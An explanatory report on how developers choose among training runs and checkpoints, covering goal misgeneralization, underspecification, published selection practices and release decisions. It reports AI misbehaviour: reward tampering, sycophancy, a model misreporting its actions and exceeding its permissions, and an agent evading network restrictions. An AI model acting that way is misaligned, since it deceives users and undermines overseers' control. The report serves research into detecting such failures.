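# Choosing among training runs when the top scorer may have learned the wrong objective

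## Why might the best-scoring run be the wrong one to keep?

Training any machine-learning model involves chance. The training program sets the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to random values, shuffles the data, and adjusts the weights until the model does well at its task. A different shuffle gives a different model. Developers therefore often train several times, or save several versions as training goes on, and keep whichever scores best on a test. This is usually sensible, but two models can get the same score by doing different things, and the difference may show up only after the developer has chosen.

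The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent (a program that learns to act) on 100,000 such levels. The agent was a neural network that took in the screen's pixels and chose moves. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour has earned reward. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right end, next to a wall.

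The trained agent reached the coin reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places within reach, the agent still jumped and dodged well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They saw this across several random starts. To test where it was heading, they built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept going, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

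Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten random starts, and found the same thing. Making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's average reward, which suggests that it collected moved coins only by bumping into them. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the moved coin slightly less often than a policy that couldn't see coins would have, but in both experiments the agents mostly ran to the end.

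In the replication, Shah and colleagues periodically checked the agent's mean reward during training and, for each random start, kept the version that scored highest. Although chosen by score, these versions still ran past the coin.

Suppose a developer has ten trained CoinRun agents that all score the same on levels where the coin is at the end. Five go for the coin and five simply go right, but the scores give the developer no reason to prefer any of the ten. This even split is hypothetical and optimistic. Published results suggest that all ten might go right, in which case no selection method would help because none of the agents would have learned to go for the coin.

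### Terms

A training run is one full execution of a training recipe, ending in one model. The recipe is everything the developer holds fixed, which *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) lists as the base model, the training data, the procedure and its settings, the software, and the policy for randomness. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at some point in a run. A candidate is any run or checkpoint the developer could keep, and the selection score is the measurement the developer uses to rank candidates. In the CoinRun replication, ten seeds gave ten runs, and mean reward was the selection score within each run.

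The intended objective is what the developer wants the model to pursue, such as getting the coin. A proxy objective is a goal or rule the model has learned that agrees with the intended objective on the training data but differs from it elsewhere, such as going right. A distinguishing input is a case where the two objectives require different behaviour, such as a level with the coin in the middle.

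We can describe a model as "pursuing" an objective based on its behaviour, without making a claim about its inner life. Shah and colleagues count a goal as consistent with a model's behaviour in some setting if the model performs well at that goal there, whether or not the network represents the goal. Several goals can therefore fit the same behaviour, as "get the coin" and "go right" both do in the training levels.

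In this report, "proxy objective" always means something the model has learned. Many writers also use "proxy" for a different problem, an imperfect score, as when a school's exam results stand in for how much its pupils have learned. In CoinRun the reward was correct, because the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for exactly that. Even a score that perfectly captured what they wanted could fail to separate the ten agents, because they measured it only on levels where the coin was at the end.

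### Wrong goal or wrong reward

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for an unintended goal, despite correct feedback in training. Shah and colleagues describe an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which doesn't count as goal misgeneralization because the agent had lost its skill. When they instead paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it competently followed the partner and kept receiving penalties, a failure nobody had designed into it.

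In reward hacking, flawed feedback lets a model earn a high reward or score in a way the developer did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward hacking by the reward that the unwanted behaviour earns. An agent that runs past a moved coin gets a low reward, so the reward function was right and the agent learned the wrong goal. A model that talks evaluators into approving a wrong answer gets a high reward, so the reward function was wrong. A developer choosing among runs can check for goal misgeneralization by applying the same measurement to different inputs, but more inputs won't help with reward hacking until the measurement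 itself improves.

It isn't always clear whether a real failure comes from goal misgeneralization or from wrong feedback, as the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) acknowledges. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. This would be goal misgeneralization if training contained so few harmful questions that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended objective did. But the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was wrong. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right. The two faults can also combine. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an experiment in which models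 were trained in settings where they could game the reward in small ways, such as flattery, and occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their reward.

It is unclear how often goal misgeneralization happens outside such experiments. Shah and colleagues say they built many of their examples to display it, so the examples tell us little about how common it is. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) found little evidence that it was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI systems at the time. The case for worrying about it when choosing among runs therefore rests more on the mechanism than on recorded incidents.

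### When the runs tie

Whether keeping the top scorer helps depends on whether runs that learned the intended objective get a higher, lower, or equal selection score compared with runs that learned the proxy.

In CoinRun, if the coin lies at the end of every level, an agent that heads right and an agent that heads for the coin take the same route and earn the same reward. Any difference between their scores comes from something else, such as how often each one dies on the way.

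D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the general condition its name. A training recipe is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning data from the same source as the training data that the developer has kept back for testing. Write $f$ for a model, $P$ for the distribution from which the training data come, and $\ell$ for a loss that measures how wrong a prediction is. The model's risk is its average loss on that distribution:

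$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big]$$

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the models that the recipe could in principle produce. Underspecification means that the set of near-optimal ones,

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \varepsilon \,\},$$

has many members for some small $\varepsilon$. (D'Amour and colleagues define the set in words, as models with similar, near-optimal risk; the explicit threshold $\varepsilon$ makes "near" precise.) The size of the set does no harm if its members behave alike everywhere. It does harm when they behave differently on other distributions, because a developer who looks only at $R_P$ has no grounds for picking one member over another.

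Shah and colleagues have a toy case small enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights from two choices that a customer, Alice, made in the past. It gives each flight a total,

$$\theta_{\text{cost}} \times \text{cost} + \theta_{\text{stops}} \times \text{stops} + \theta_{\text{night}} \times \text{night},$$

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and it books the flight with the highest total. Alice's real tastes correspond to the weights $(-1, -5, -3)$: she dislikes paying more, strongly dislikes stops, and dislikes flying at night. In her first choice she took a non-stop night flight that cost 7, over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. Her real weights give those flights totals of $-10$, $-12$ and $-13$, so they pick the one she took. Now try the weights $(1, -5, 2)$, which describe someone who enjoys high prices and night flights.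 The totals are 9, 1 and 3, and the same flight wins. The two sets of weights agree on Alice's second choice as well, so both have perfect accuracy on the training data. The assistant that learned the second set goes on to book her an expensive night flight, the worst option on the list.

Every flight that Alice turned down had a stop, so her choices showed almost nothing about her preferences on cost or night flying. More examples of the same kind would not have helped. Similarly, in CoinRun, the two objectives would still score the same after another million levels with the coin at the end.

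### When the proxy runs score higher

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with what they call structural conflict, where the best possible score on the training distribution requires the model to rely on something the developer doesn't want it to use. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions from photographs. Doctors had drawn surgical ink around lesions they judged cancerous, and the network relied heavily on the ink. The doctors may have known things that the photograph didn't show, so the ink carried real information about the diagnosis. A network that used it would score higher on held-out photographs than one that used only the lesion. But there would be no ink in a clinic where the network is supposed to help make the diagnosis, so choosing by held-out score favours networks that will fail there.

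A flawed reward can also give higher scores to runs that learned a proxy for the intended objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that a model that deceives its human overseers into giving good ratings can reach a lower training loss than a model that does what its developers want. This is an argument about a mechanism, and the paper expresses the most uncertainty about whether training would produce the long-term unintended goals that would make such a model dangerous.

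Even when the reward is correct, a run that learned a proxy may score highest if the proxy is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work by Singh and others, which found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when trained on a substitute for it. An agent pursuing "go right" has something to do at every step, whereas the coin gives a reward only once. A run that learned the easier goal could be ahead when the developer stops training and compares scores, though neither CoinRun experiment tested this.

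D'Amour and colleagues suggest a rough way to tell underspecification from structural conflict. Runs of one recipe should all show the same defect under structural conflict, since the score pushes them all the same way, but should differ from one another under underspecification. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports such differences in speech recognition, where six seeds performed nearly the same on familiar recordings but very differently on unfamiliar ones.

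A defect shared across seeds is only a rough sign of structural conflict, as CoinRun shows. Its agents went right across seeds, even though the reward did not favour going right. Langosco and colleagues attribute this to underspecification together with the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A shared defect may therefore come from the training method rather than from a score that favours the proxy.

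### When the intended runs score higher

If the score covers enough inputs on which the intended objective and a wrong one lead to different behavior, runs with the intended objective score higher, and keeping the top scorer is right. Ranking by score also weeds out runs that failed outright, which can be rejected without knowing what objective they learned. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* describes a recipe in which most seeds scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the acceptable level, several of them to near chance.

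When few training levels distinguish the intended objective from a proxy, a run that learned the proxy can score almost as well as one that learned the intended objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap. The reward is scaled so that an agent's total on any level lies between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is the share of training levels that are distinguishing. On all other levels, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly also does the best possible by the intended objective. It can lose at most one point on each distinguishing level, so its average is at most $\alpha$ below the best agent's. Training never finds the exact optimum. If it stops anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best average, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can produce an agent that pursues the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove only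 that this outcome is possible, because its likelihood depends on inductive bias, which they don't model.

The same bound limits how much selection can help. Suppose one level in a thousand is distinguishing, so the intended run leads by at most 0.001. If two runs each succeed on about 90% of levels, and the developer tests each on 1,000 randomly drawn levels, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.013 from chance alone, thirteen times the lead. The developer would need roughly 700,000 levels per run for the lead to equal two standard errors, though testing both runs on the same levels would reduce that number. With a 1,000-level test, picking the higher score would be only slightly better than picking at random.

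A larger share of distinguishing levels widens the gap between the scores and also makes training more likely to produce the intended objective. Langosco and colleagues saw a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. But a developer who has only a list of scores can't tell whether the top agent learned the intended objective. Suppose the ten CoinRun agents score between 9.3 and 9.6. The agent at 9.6 might go for the coin and pick up the few that lie elsewhere, or it might go right and die a little less often than the others. Testing it on levels with the coin moved would show which, but a developer who thought to build those levels would probably already suspect that the agents had learned to go right.

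## How do developers choose which run to keep?

Developers usually choose among models many times during development, rather than once from a set of finished models. Each choice determines which model the next stage of training starts from. Candidates come from both pre-training, in which a large language model learns to predict text from a very large collection, and the post-training that follows, in which the developer teaches it to follow instructions, give useful answers and refuse dangerous requests.

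### The usual sequence

Two published accounts together cover most of the process. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI post-trained a family of open models, from trial runs to finished weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers the later steps, from a finished candidate to its release in ChatGPT.

Developers usually start with a hyperparameter sweep. Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The developer trains a model at each setting, scores all the models on the same evaluations, and keeps the setting with the best average score. Developers choose training data similarly, by training on several mixtures and comparing the results.

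Once the recipe is fixed, the developer may repeat the run with other seeds, and saves checkpoints during each run. The last checkpoint isn't always the best. When Lambert and colleagues used reinforcement learning, the reward on training problems kept rising, but the average score across all their evaluations typically fell as the model moved further from its starting point. So they scored a checkpoint every 100 training steps for their smallest model and every 40 for the next size up, and kept one from before the end of the run.

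The scores at all these steps come from development evaluations, which are tests whose results the developer sees while still building the model. The developer can also average the weights of several runs into one model, called a model soup, and consider it as another candidate.

By this point there may be only one candidate left. At OpenAI it goes through more benchmark tests, covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talk to it, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations follow, and a candidate that fails them can't launch. In 2025 the evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had evaluations for deception and hallucination, but used them more to track overall progress than to stop a launch. Finally, a small share of users get the new model in an A/B test, which compares their ratings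 and usage with those of people on the old one.

The early steps rank candidates against each other and keep only the top-ranked one, while the safety evaluations compare a candidate with a fixed threshold. A run that the developer dropped in the sweep, perhaps for scoring half a point too low, may therefore never reach the human testers or the full safety evaluations. In that case, the developer won't find out whether it would have behaved better than the winner.

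### Dropping candidates early

Developers drop some candidate runs early because finishing all of them costs too much. This is safe only if a run's early measurements predict its later ones.

Two such measurements conflicted when OpenAI built InstructGPT, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). In the first stage of post-training, they trained the model on example answers, going through them 16 times. The loss on held-out examples was already getting worse after the first pass, which would normally be a reason to stop. But longer training improved the scores from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which answers people prefer, and human raters also preferred the results. The team chose its final fine-tuned model by reward-model score. The human ratings support that choice, at least if the aim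 was to produce answers that raters like.

With pre-training the stakes are higher, because a run can last months and the developer would like to know early which version will respond best to fine-tuning. The usual measurement is perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the text that actually comes next. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words),

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big).$$

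A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens at each step.

Larger models tend to have lower perplexity and also do better after fine-tuning. It is less obvious whether perplexity can also rank models of the same size. Zeng, Hui and colleagues tested this in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025). They took a one-billion-parameter model and continued its pre-training in 50 ways, changing the training objective, the mix of sources and the filtering of the data. They then fine-tuned all 50 variants on three groups of tasks: commonsense reasoning, answering questions from retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs of variants, they checked whether a measurement taken before fine-tuning predicted which model did better afterwards.

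Choosing the model with the better perplexity was wrong for 67%, 62% and 65% of pairs on the three groups of tasks. Random choice would have been wrong half the time, so a developer would have done better to choose the model with the worse perplexity. This is probably partly because some variants were trained to predict the next token, which is what perplexity measures, while others were trained to fill in deleted stretches of text, which earlier work had found to help with fine-tuning.

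Other measurements did better. The best single measurement for each of the three groups of tasks was wrong in 30%, 23% and 30% of pairs. One of these was a version of perplexity computed on deleted stretches of text, and another was the model's score on document questions after seeing five worked examples. A classifier that combined five measurements was wrong about a quarter of the time on models it hadn't seen. It was right about 90% of the time for the fifth of pairs with the largest gap between the two models after fine-tuning, but close to chance for the fifth with the smallest.

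Zeng and colleagues suggest using the classifier to shorten a list of candidates, and it worked well for this, always ranking the best model among its top seven or eight. But they tested only one small model size and only measurements from the end of pre-training, so the error rates may not apply to a large run stopped halfway. They also measured only task performance after fine-tuning. If early measurements often fail to predict performance, there is little reason to trust them to predict something they measure even less directly, such as which objective a model will end up with.

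### What the Tülu 3 team compared

Lambert and colleagues started from Llama 3.1, a set of pre-trained models from Meta with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (8B, 70B and 405B). They trained each model first with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then with preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model only when a program could verify that its answer was correct. Their selection score was a plain average of twelve development evaluations covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following and safety.

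They published the scores of many of the candidates they rejected:

| Choice | Candidates listed | Range of average scores | Score of the one kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-tuning method and settings | 11 | 46.8–57.3 | 57.3, then tuned further |
| Preference data, 8B | 14 mixtures | 60.5–62.3 | 62.0 |
| Format for chat messages | 5 | 51.6–53.0 | 52.8 |
| Fine-tuning seed, 8B | 5 | 59.8–60.1 | 60.1 |
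| Fine-tuning seed, 70B | 3 | 70.0–72.6 | 72.6 |
| Preference-tuning learning rate, 70B | 6, over two data mixtures | 71.1–74.4 | 74.4 |

The rows come from different points in development, so their scores aren't comparable with each other.

The seed made little difference for the 8B model. At 70B, the same recipe scored 71.8, 70.0 and 72.6 with three different seeds. The team kept the best run, about 1.1 points above the average. They also tried model soups. The best soup scored 60.2 at 8B and 72.5 at 70B, almost the same as the best single run, so they used single runs at both sizes for consistency.

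In the 70B runs, which learning rate scored higher depended on the data mixture. The higher of two rates scored 1.6 points better with one mixture but 3.2 points worse with the mixture the team finally used. If the team had fixed the learning rate using the first mixture, they would have rejected the setting they ended up using. Gaps of this size are also hard to interpret because changing only the seed can move a 70B model's score by 2.6 points, although that spread comes from the earlier, supervised stage.

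In a few cases the team chose a slightly lower-scoring option for other reasons. The top-scoring chat format would have caused inconsistencies later in training, so they took one that scored 0.2 lower. The best data mixture for the 8B model left out a set of prompts that taught it to follow precise instructions. The team cared about that skill, so they put the prompts back in, which lowered the average by 0.3 points. They also considered compute. With little tuning, preference tuning by reinforcement learning scored slightly lower than a simpler method. It also took 28 hours on two machines, while the simpler method took four hours on one, so the team used the simpler method.

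The computing power needed for training probably also explains why the larger models had fewer candidates. Fine-tuning the 8B model once took 192 GPU-hours (32 processors for six hours), and the 70B model took 3,200. For the 405B model, Lambert and colleagues say that cost limited their tuning. They stopped its reinforcement learning early for lack of computing power and used the last checkpoint they had saved as the final model. If this is typical, developers have the fewest candidates to choose from when training takes the most computing power.

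### Checking the choice on tests nobody had looked at

A developer who uses the same twelve evaluations to make dozens of choices may end up with a model that is good at those evaluations and not much else. To check for this, Lambert and colleagues set aside a second group of tests for the same skills and didn't look at the scores on those tests until they had finished developing the models.

The team's choices held up on average. The final 8B and 70B models had the best or joint-best average score on both the development tests and the unseen tests. But for some skills the gains didn't transfer. One development test, IFEval, checks whether a model follows instructions such as "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs". It uses 25 kinds of instruction, and the team had generated training data for all of them. They then wrote a new test with 52 other kinds. The final 70B model scored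 83.2 on IFEval and 27.8 on the new test.

That comparison doesn't prove much by itself, since the new instructions may just be harder. An experiment in which the team removed its synthetic training prompts, including the ones for following instructions, gives better evidence. The 8B model's score on the old test, which the team used for selection, fell from 72.8 to 53.6, but its score on the new test, which uses unfamiliar instructions, went from 17.6 to 18.0. This suggests the prompts had raised the selection score without making the model better at following unfamiliar instructions.

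The mathematics results were similar. Preference tuning raised the 8B model's score from 31.5 to 42.0 on the development test, but only from 32.3 to 33.0 on the unseen one. The team suspects a formatting problem. Their models had learned to write answers in the notation required by the development test, and they used it even where the unseen test didn't require it, which interfered with both the reasoning and the automatic marking.

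The team had no unseen test for safety, so it couldn't check those choices in the same way. The safety score averages six tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, two of which also check that it answers harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse. This score fell as training went on. For the 8B model, it went from 93.1 after supervised fine-tuning to 87.2 after preference tuning and 85.5 at the end, while the overall average rose from about 60 to 65. On one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to talk a model out of refusing), the score dropped from 88.3 to 62.0.

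A developer could accept this drop in safety because safety counts for only one-twelfth of the selection score, so a fall of 7.6 points lowers the average by about 0.6. Over the same stages, the model gained 22 points on a test of how often a judge prefers its answers to another model's, which raised the average by 1.8. On the two tests that include harmless requests, the model's score rose from 90.4 to 93.3 on one and fell from 86.7 to 78.8 on the other. The final 8B model was still well ahead of Meta's own post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 75.2 on safety. The result isn't alarming, but it shows that selecting by average score can favor a model that has become worse at what a developer might care about most.

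### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the answer they prefer. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model, and developers advertise their place on its leaderboard. Developers can also test unreleased models there privately.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site leading up to the release of Llama 4 in April 2025. They objected that a developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best result will get an inflated rating, partly by luck. To show the effect of luck, they entered two identical copies of one model, which received different ratings. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

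The Arena replied that any developer may test unreleased models, that choosing the version people like best is a normal part of building a product, and that new votes after release soon correct a score that started too high by luck. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about luck, provided those votes are for the same model that people can use.

Meta announced a rating that put its Llama 4 Maverick model second on the Arena's leaderboard, but the rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, and Meta released a different one. The Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it changed its own rules. The released version ranked around 32nd when the Arena added it. The Arena also published about 2,000 of the experimental version's contests and said that style and tone had been an important factor in the votes.

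The candidates here were the 27 private variants, and they were scored by Arena users' votes. Nobody outside Meta knows how the variants differed, whether they came from separate training runs, or what other measurements Meta considered. The case does show how much the version that users vote for most can differ from another version by the same developer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with an updated version. The new model was sycophantic: it flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy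 in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's longer account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The update's benchmark results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and launched the update. It has since called this the wrong decision.

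The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new model had also been partly trained on. OpenAI's account doesn't explicitly identify this as a weakness, but a model that has learned to earn approval will tend to do well in a test that counts approval, whether or not its answers are good for users. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy directly.

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks. In hindsight that is clearly right, but the testers' warning was vague. None of them had named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they had doubts about most updates, stopping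 whenever a tester felt uneasy would block many that were fine.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and let volunteers try some updates before launch.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

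In September 2026 OpenAI made the opposite decision and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. It said on 28 September that the model hadn't met its standards for safety and alignment. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model didn't accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back.

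The new model was better by other measures. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up before finishing a task. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model also sometimes used external tools when doing so was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between a model that pushes through obstacles and one that stays within its permissions.

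If OpenAI had ranked the two models only by how many difficult tasks they finished, the new one would presumably have won. A model that stops to ask permission may finish fewer tasks than one that carries on without asking, so the unwanted behaviour could raise a model's score. This is a guess, and OpenAI hasn't published the scores.

The decision fits OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o rollback, that deception could block a launch. But OpenAI was also under unusual pressure at the time. A few days earlier, it had disclosed that an agent in training had got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, and that it had paused training and tool use for its most capable models. Mint reports that this agent ran on a different model from the one OpenAI held back. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the same test results would have stopped the release without that pressure.

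Digital Trends reports that OpenAI plans to find out what caused the regression and keep refining the underlying model. It isn't clear whether OpenAI will go back to an earlier checkpoint or train the current one further. Further training could remove the behaviour, or it could just teach the model to pass the tests.

### What developers don't disclose

The biggest gap is how many runs developers discard, and why. Even Lambert and colleagues, who are far more open than most, describe their table of 14 data mixtures as only some of their experiments. They do discuss methods they abandoned, such as an online version of preference tuning that brought little or no improvement on one mathematics test and worsened results on another. But they don't say how many runs they started, or how many they discarded for low scores and how many for odd behaviour.

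Some developers publish intermediate stages of training as well as finished models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later family of open models, promises access to the whole "model flow", which includes both. Outsiders can use this to see how a model's behaviour changed during training and whether an earlier checkpoint would have been a better choice. To judge the choice between runs, they would also need the runs the developers rejected.

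In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI openly admits the mistake but gives no scores. It also doesn't say how large the A/B test was, how many testers had doubts, or whether other versions of the update were available. The reports on GPT-6.1 Astra leave out how often the model deceived users or exceeded its permissions, what threshold OpenAI had set, and whether any other checkpoint would have passed.

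Readers can't tell how much of a winning score is luck unless they know how many runs the developer compared, since the best of 50 runs will usually look better than the best of three trained with the same recipe. They also need to know why the developer rejected the other runs. If a developer had rejected nine runs for deceptive behaviour and released the tenth, that would matter when judging the tenth, but a typical release announcement wouldn't include it.

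## How differently do runs with the same score behave?

Outsiders rarely see the runs that a developer rejected, but researchers can produce their own set of runs by training a small model many times and changing only the random seed. In several such experiments, runs that scored within about a point of each other on the ordinary test differed by tens of points on other inputs. In other experiments, the runs behaved almost the same.

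### Word overlap in BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small final layer that gives the answer.

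On held-out MNLI pairs, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same answer to about 93% of the pairs.

The researchers then tested the runs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. This fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, the runs' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. Guessing would have scored 50%, because HANS asks only whether the first sentence implies the second.

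The shortcut is a proxy objective in the same sense as "go right" in CoinRun. The worst of the 100 runs followed it on every swapped pair, and the best still followed it on about a third of them. So even a developer who had tested for swaps wouldn't have found a run that reliably distinguished subject from object.

Swapped pairs were among the cases where the runs' scores varied most. The shortcut gives the right answer on half of the 30 kinds of pair in HANS, and nearly all the runs did well on those. On pairs such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", every run scored 4% or less. Choosing among the 100 runs would make almost no difference there, because they all made the same mistake.

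### Damaged photographs and an unfamiliar camera

D'Amour and colleagues made a similar comparison with image classifiers. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, 50 times on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection, 30 times with different seeds and ways of setting the new starting weights.

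They then ran stress tests, which test behaviour that the ordinary held-out score doesn't measure. Some used the ImageNet test photographs with heavy damage, such as pixelation. Another, ObjectNet, shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, followed by the standard deviation between runs.

| Test | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
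| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 runs' scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores on pixelated images followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 runs would be about 11 points apart. The test has 50,000 images, so the random choice of images can't explain a spread that large.

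For both networks, ordinary accuracy correlated only weakly with accuracy on damaged images, and all the confidence intervals included zero. With only 50 runs of one network and 30 of the other, those intervals are wide enough to allow a modest relationship. On ObjectNet, the BiT runs with higher ordinary accuracy did tend to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

These are mostly differences in skill. A classifier that handles pixelation badly isn't necessarily pursuing a different objective. But a developer choosing among runs faces the same problem whether the runs differ in skill or in objective.

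D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in a medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned ten copies that differed only in their random starting weights, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies differed more on these images than on the ordinary test. Some extra variation was inevitable because the new camera's test had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the ordinary one. But a statistical check suggested that sample size alone didn't explain it ($p = 0.007$).

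Two of the copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities of disease for images from each of the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for images from the new camera. A hospital that bought the new camera could therefore get good or bad probabilities depending on which copy the developer had kept.

### Which object a maze agent goes for

The maze experiments come closer to showing a difference in objectives. Langosco and colleagues, who trained the CoinRun agent, also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem, as if it had learned to seek yellow things rather than lines.

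In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) rebuilt this experiment with smaller mazes. That cut training time from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. Within each experiment they changed only the seed, which set the network's starting weights and the mazes it trained in.

Skill and preference were measured separately. A skilled agent reaches an object in about 4 steps, while one moving at random takes about 96. Preference was measured by how often the agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so a rate of 80% was treated as a full preference.

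Most of the first 100 agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents went for the line, others still went for the gem, and most remained skilled. In mazes with plain black backgrounds, 100 newly trained agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one, although many had no strong preference.

Computers store an image as separate amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by looking for red or by looking for green, and both work equally well in training. The seed influences which one it learns. Agents' preferences between the red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The apparent preference for colour over shape therefore depended partly on which colour channel the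 agent had happened to learn to use.

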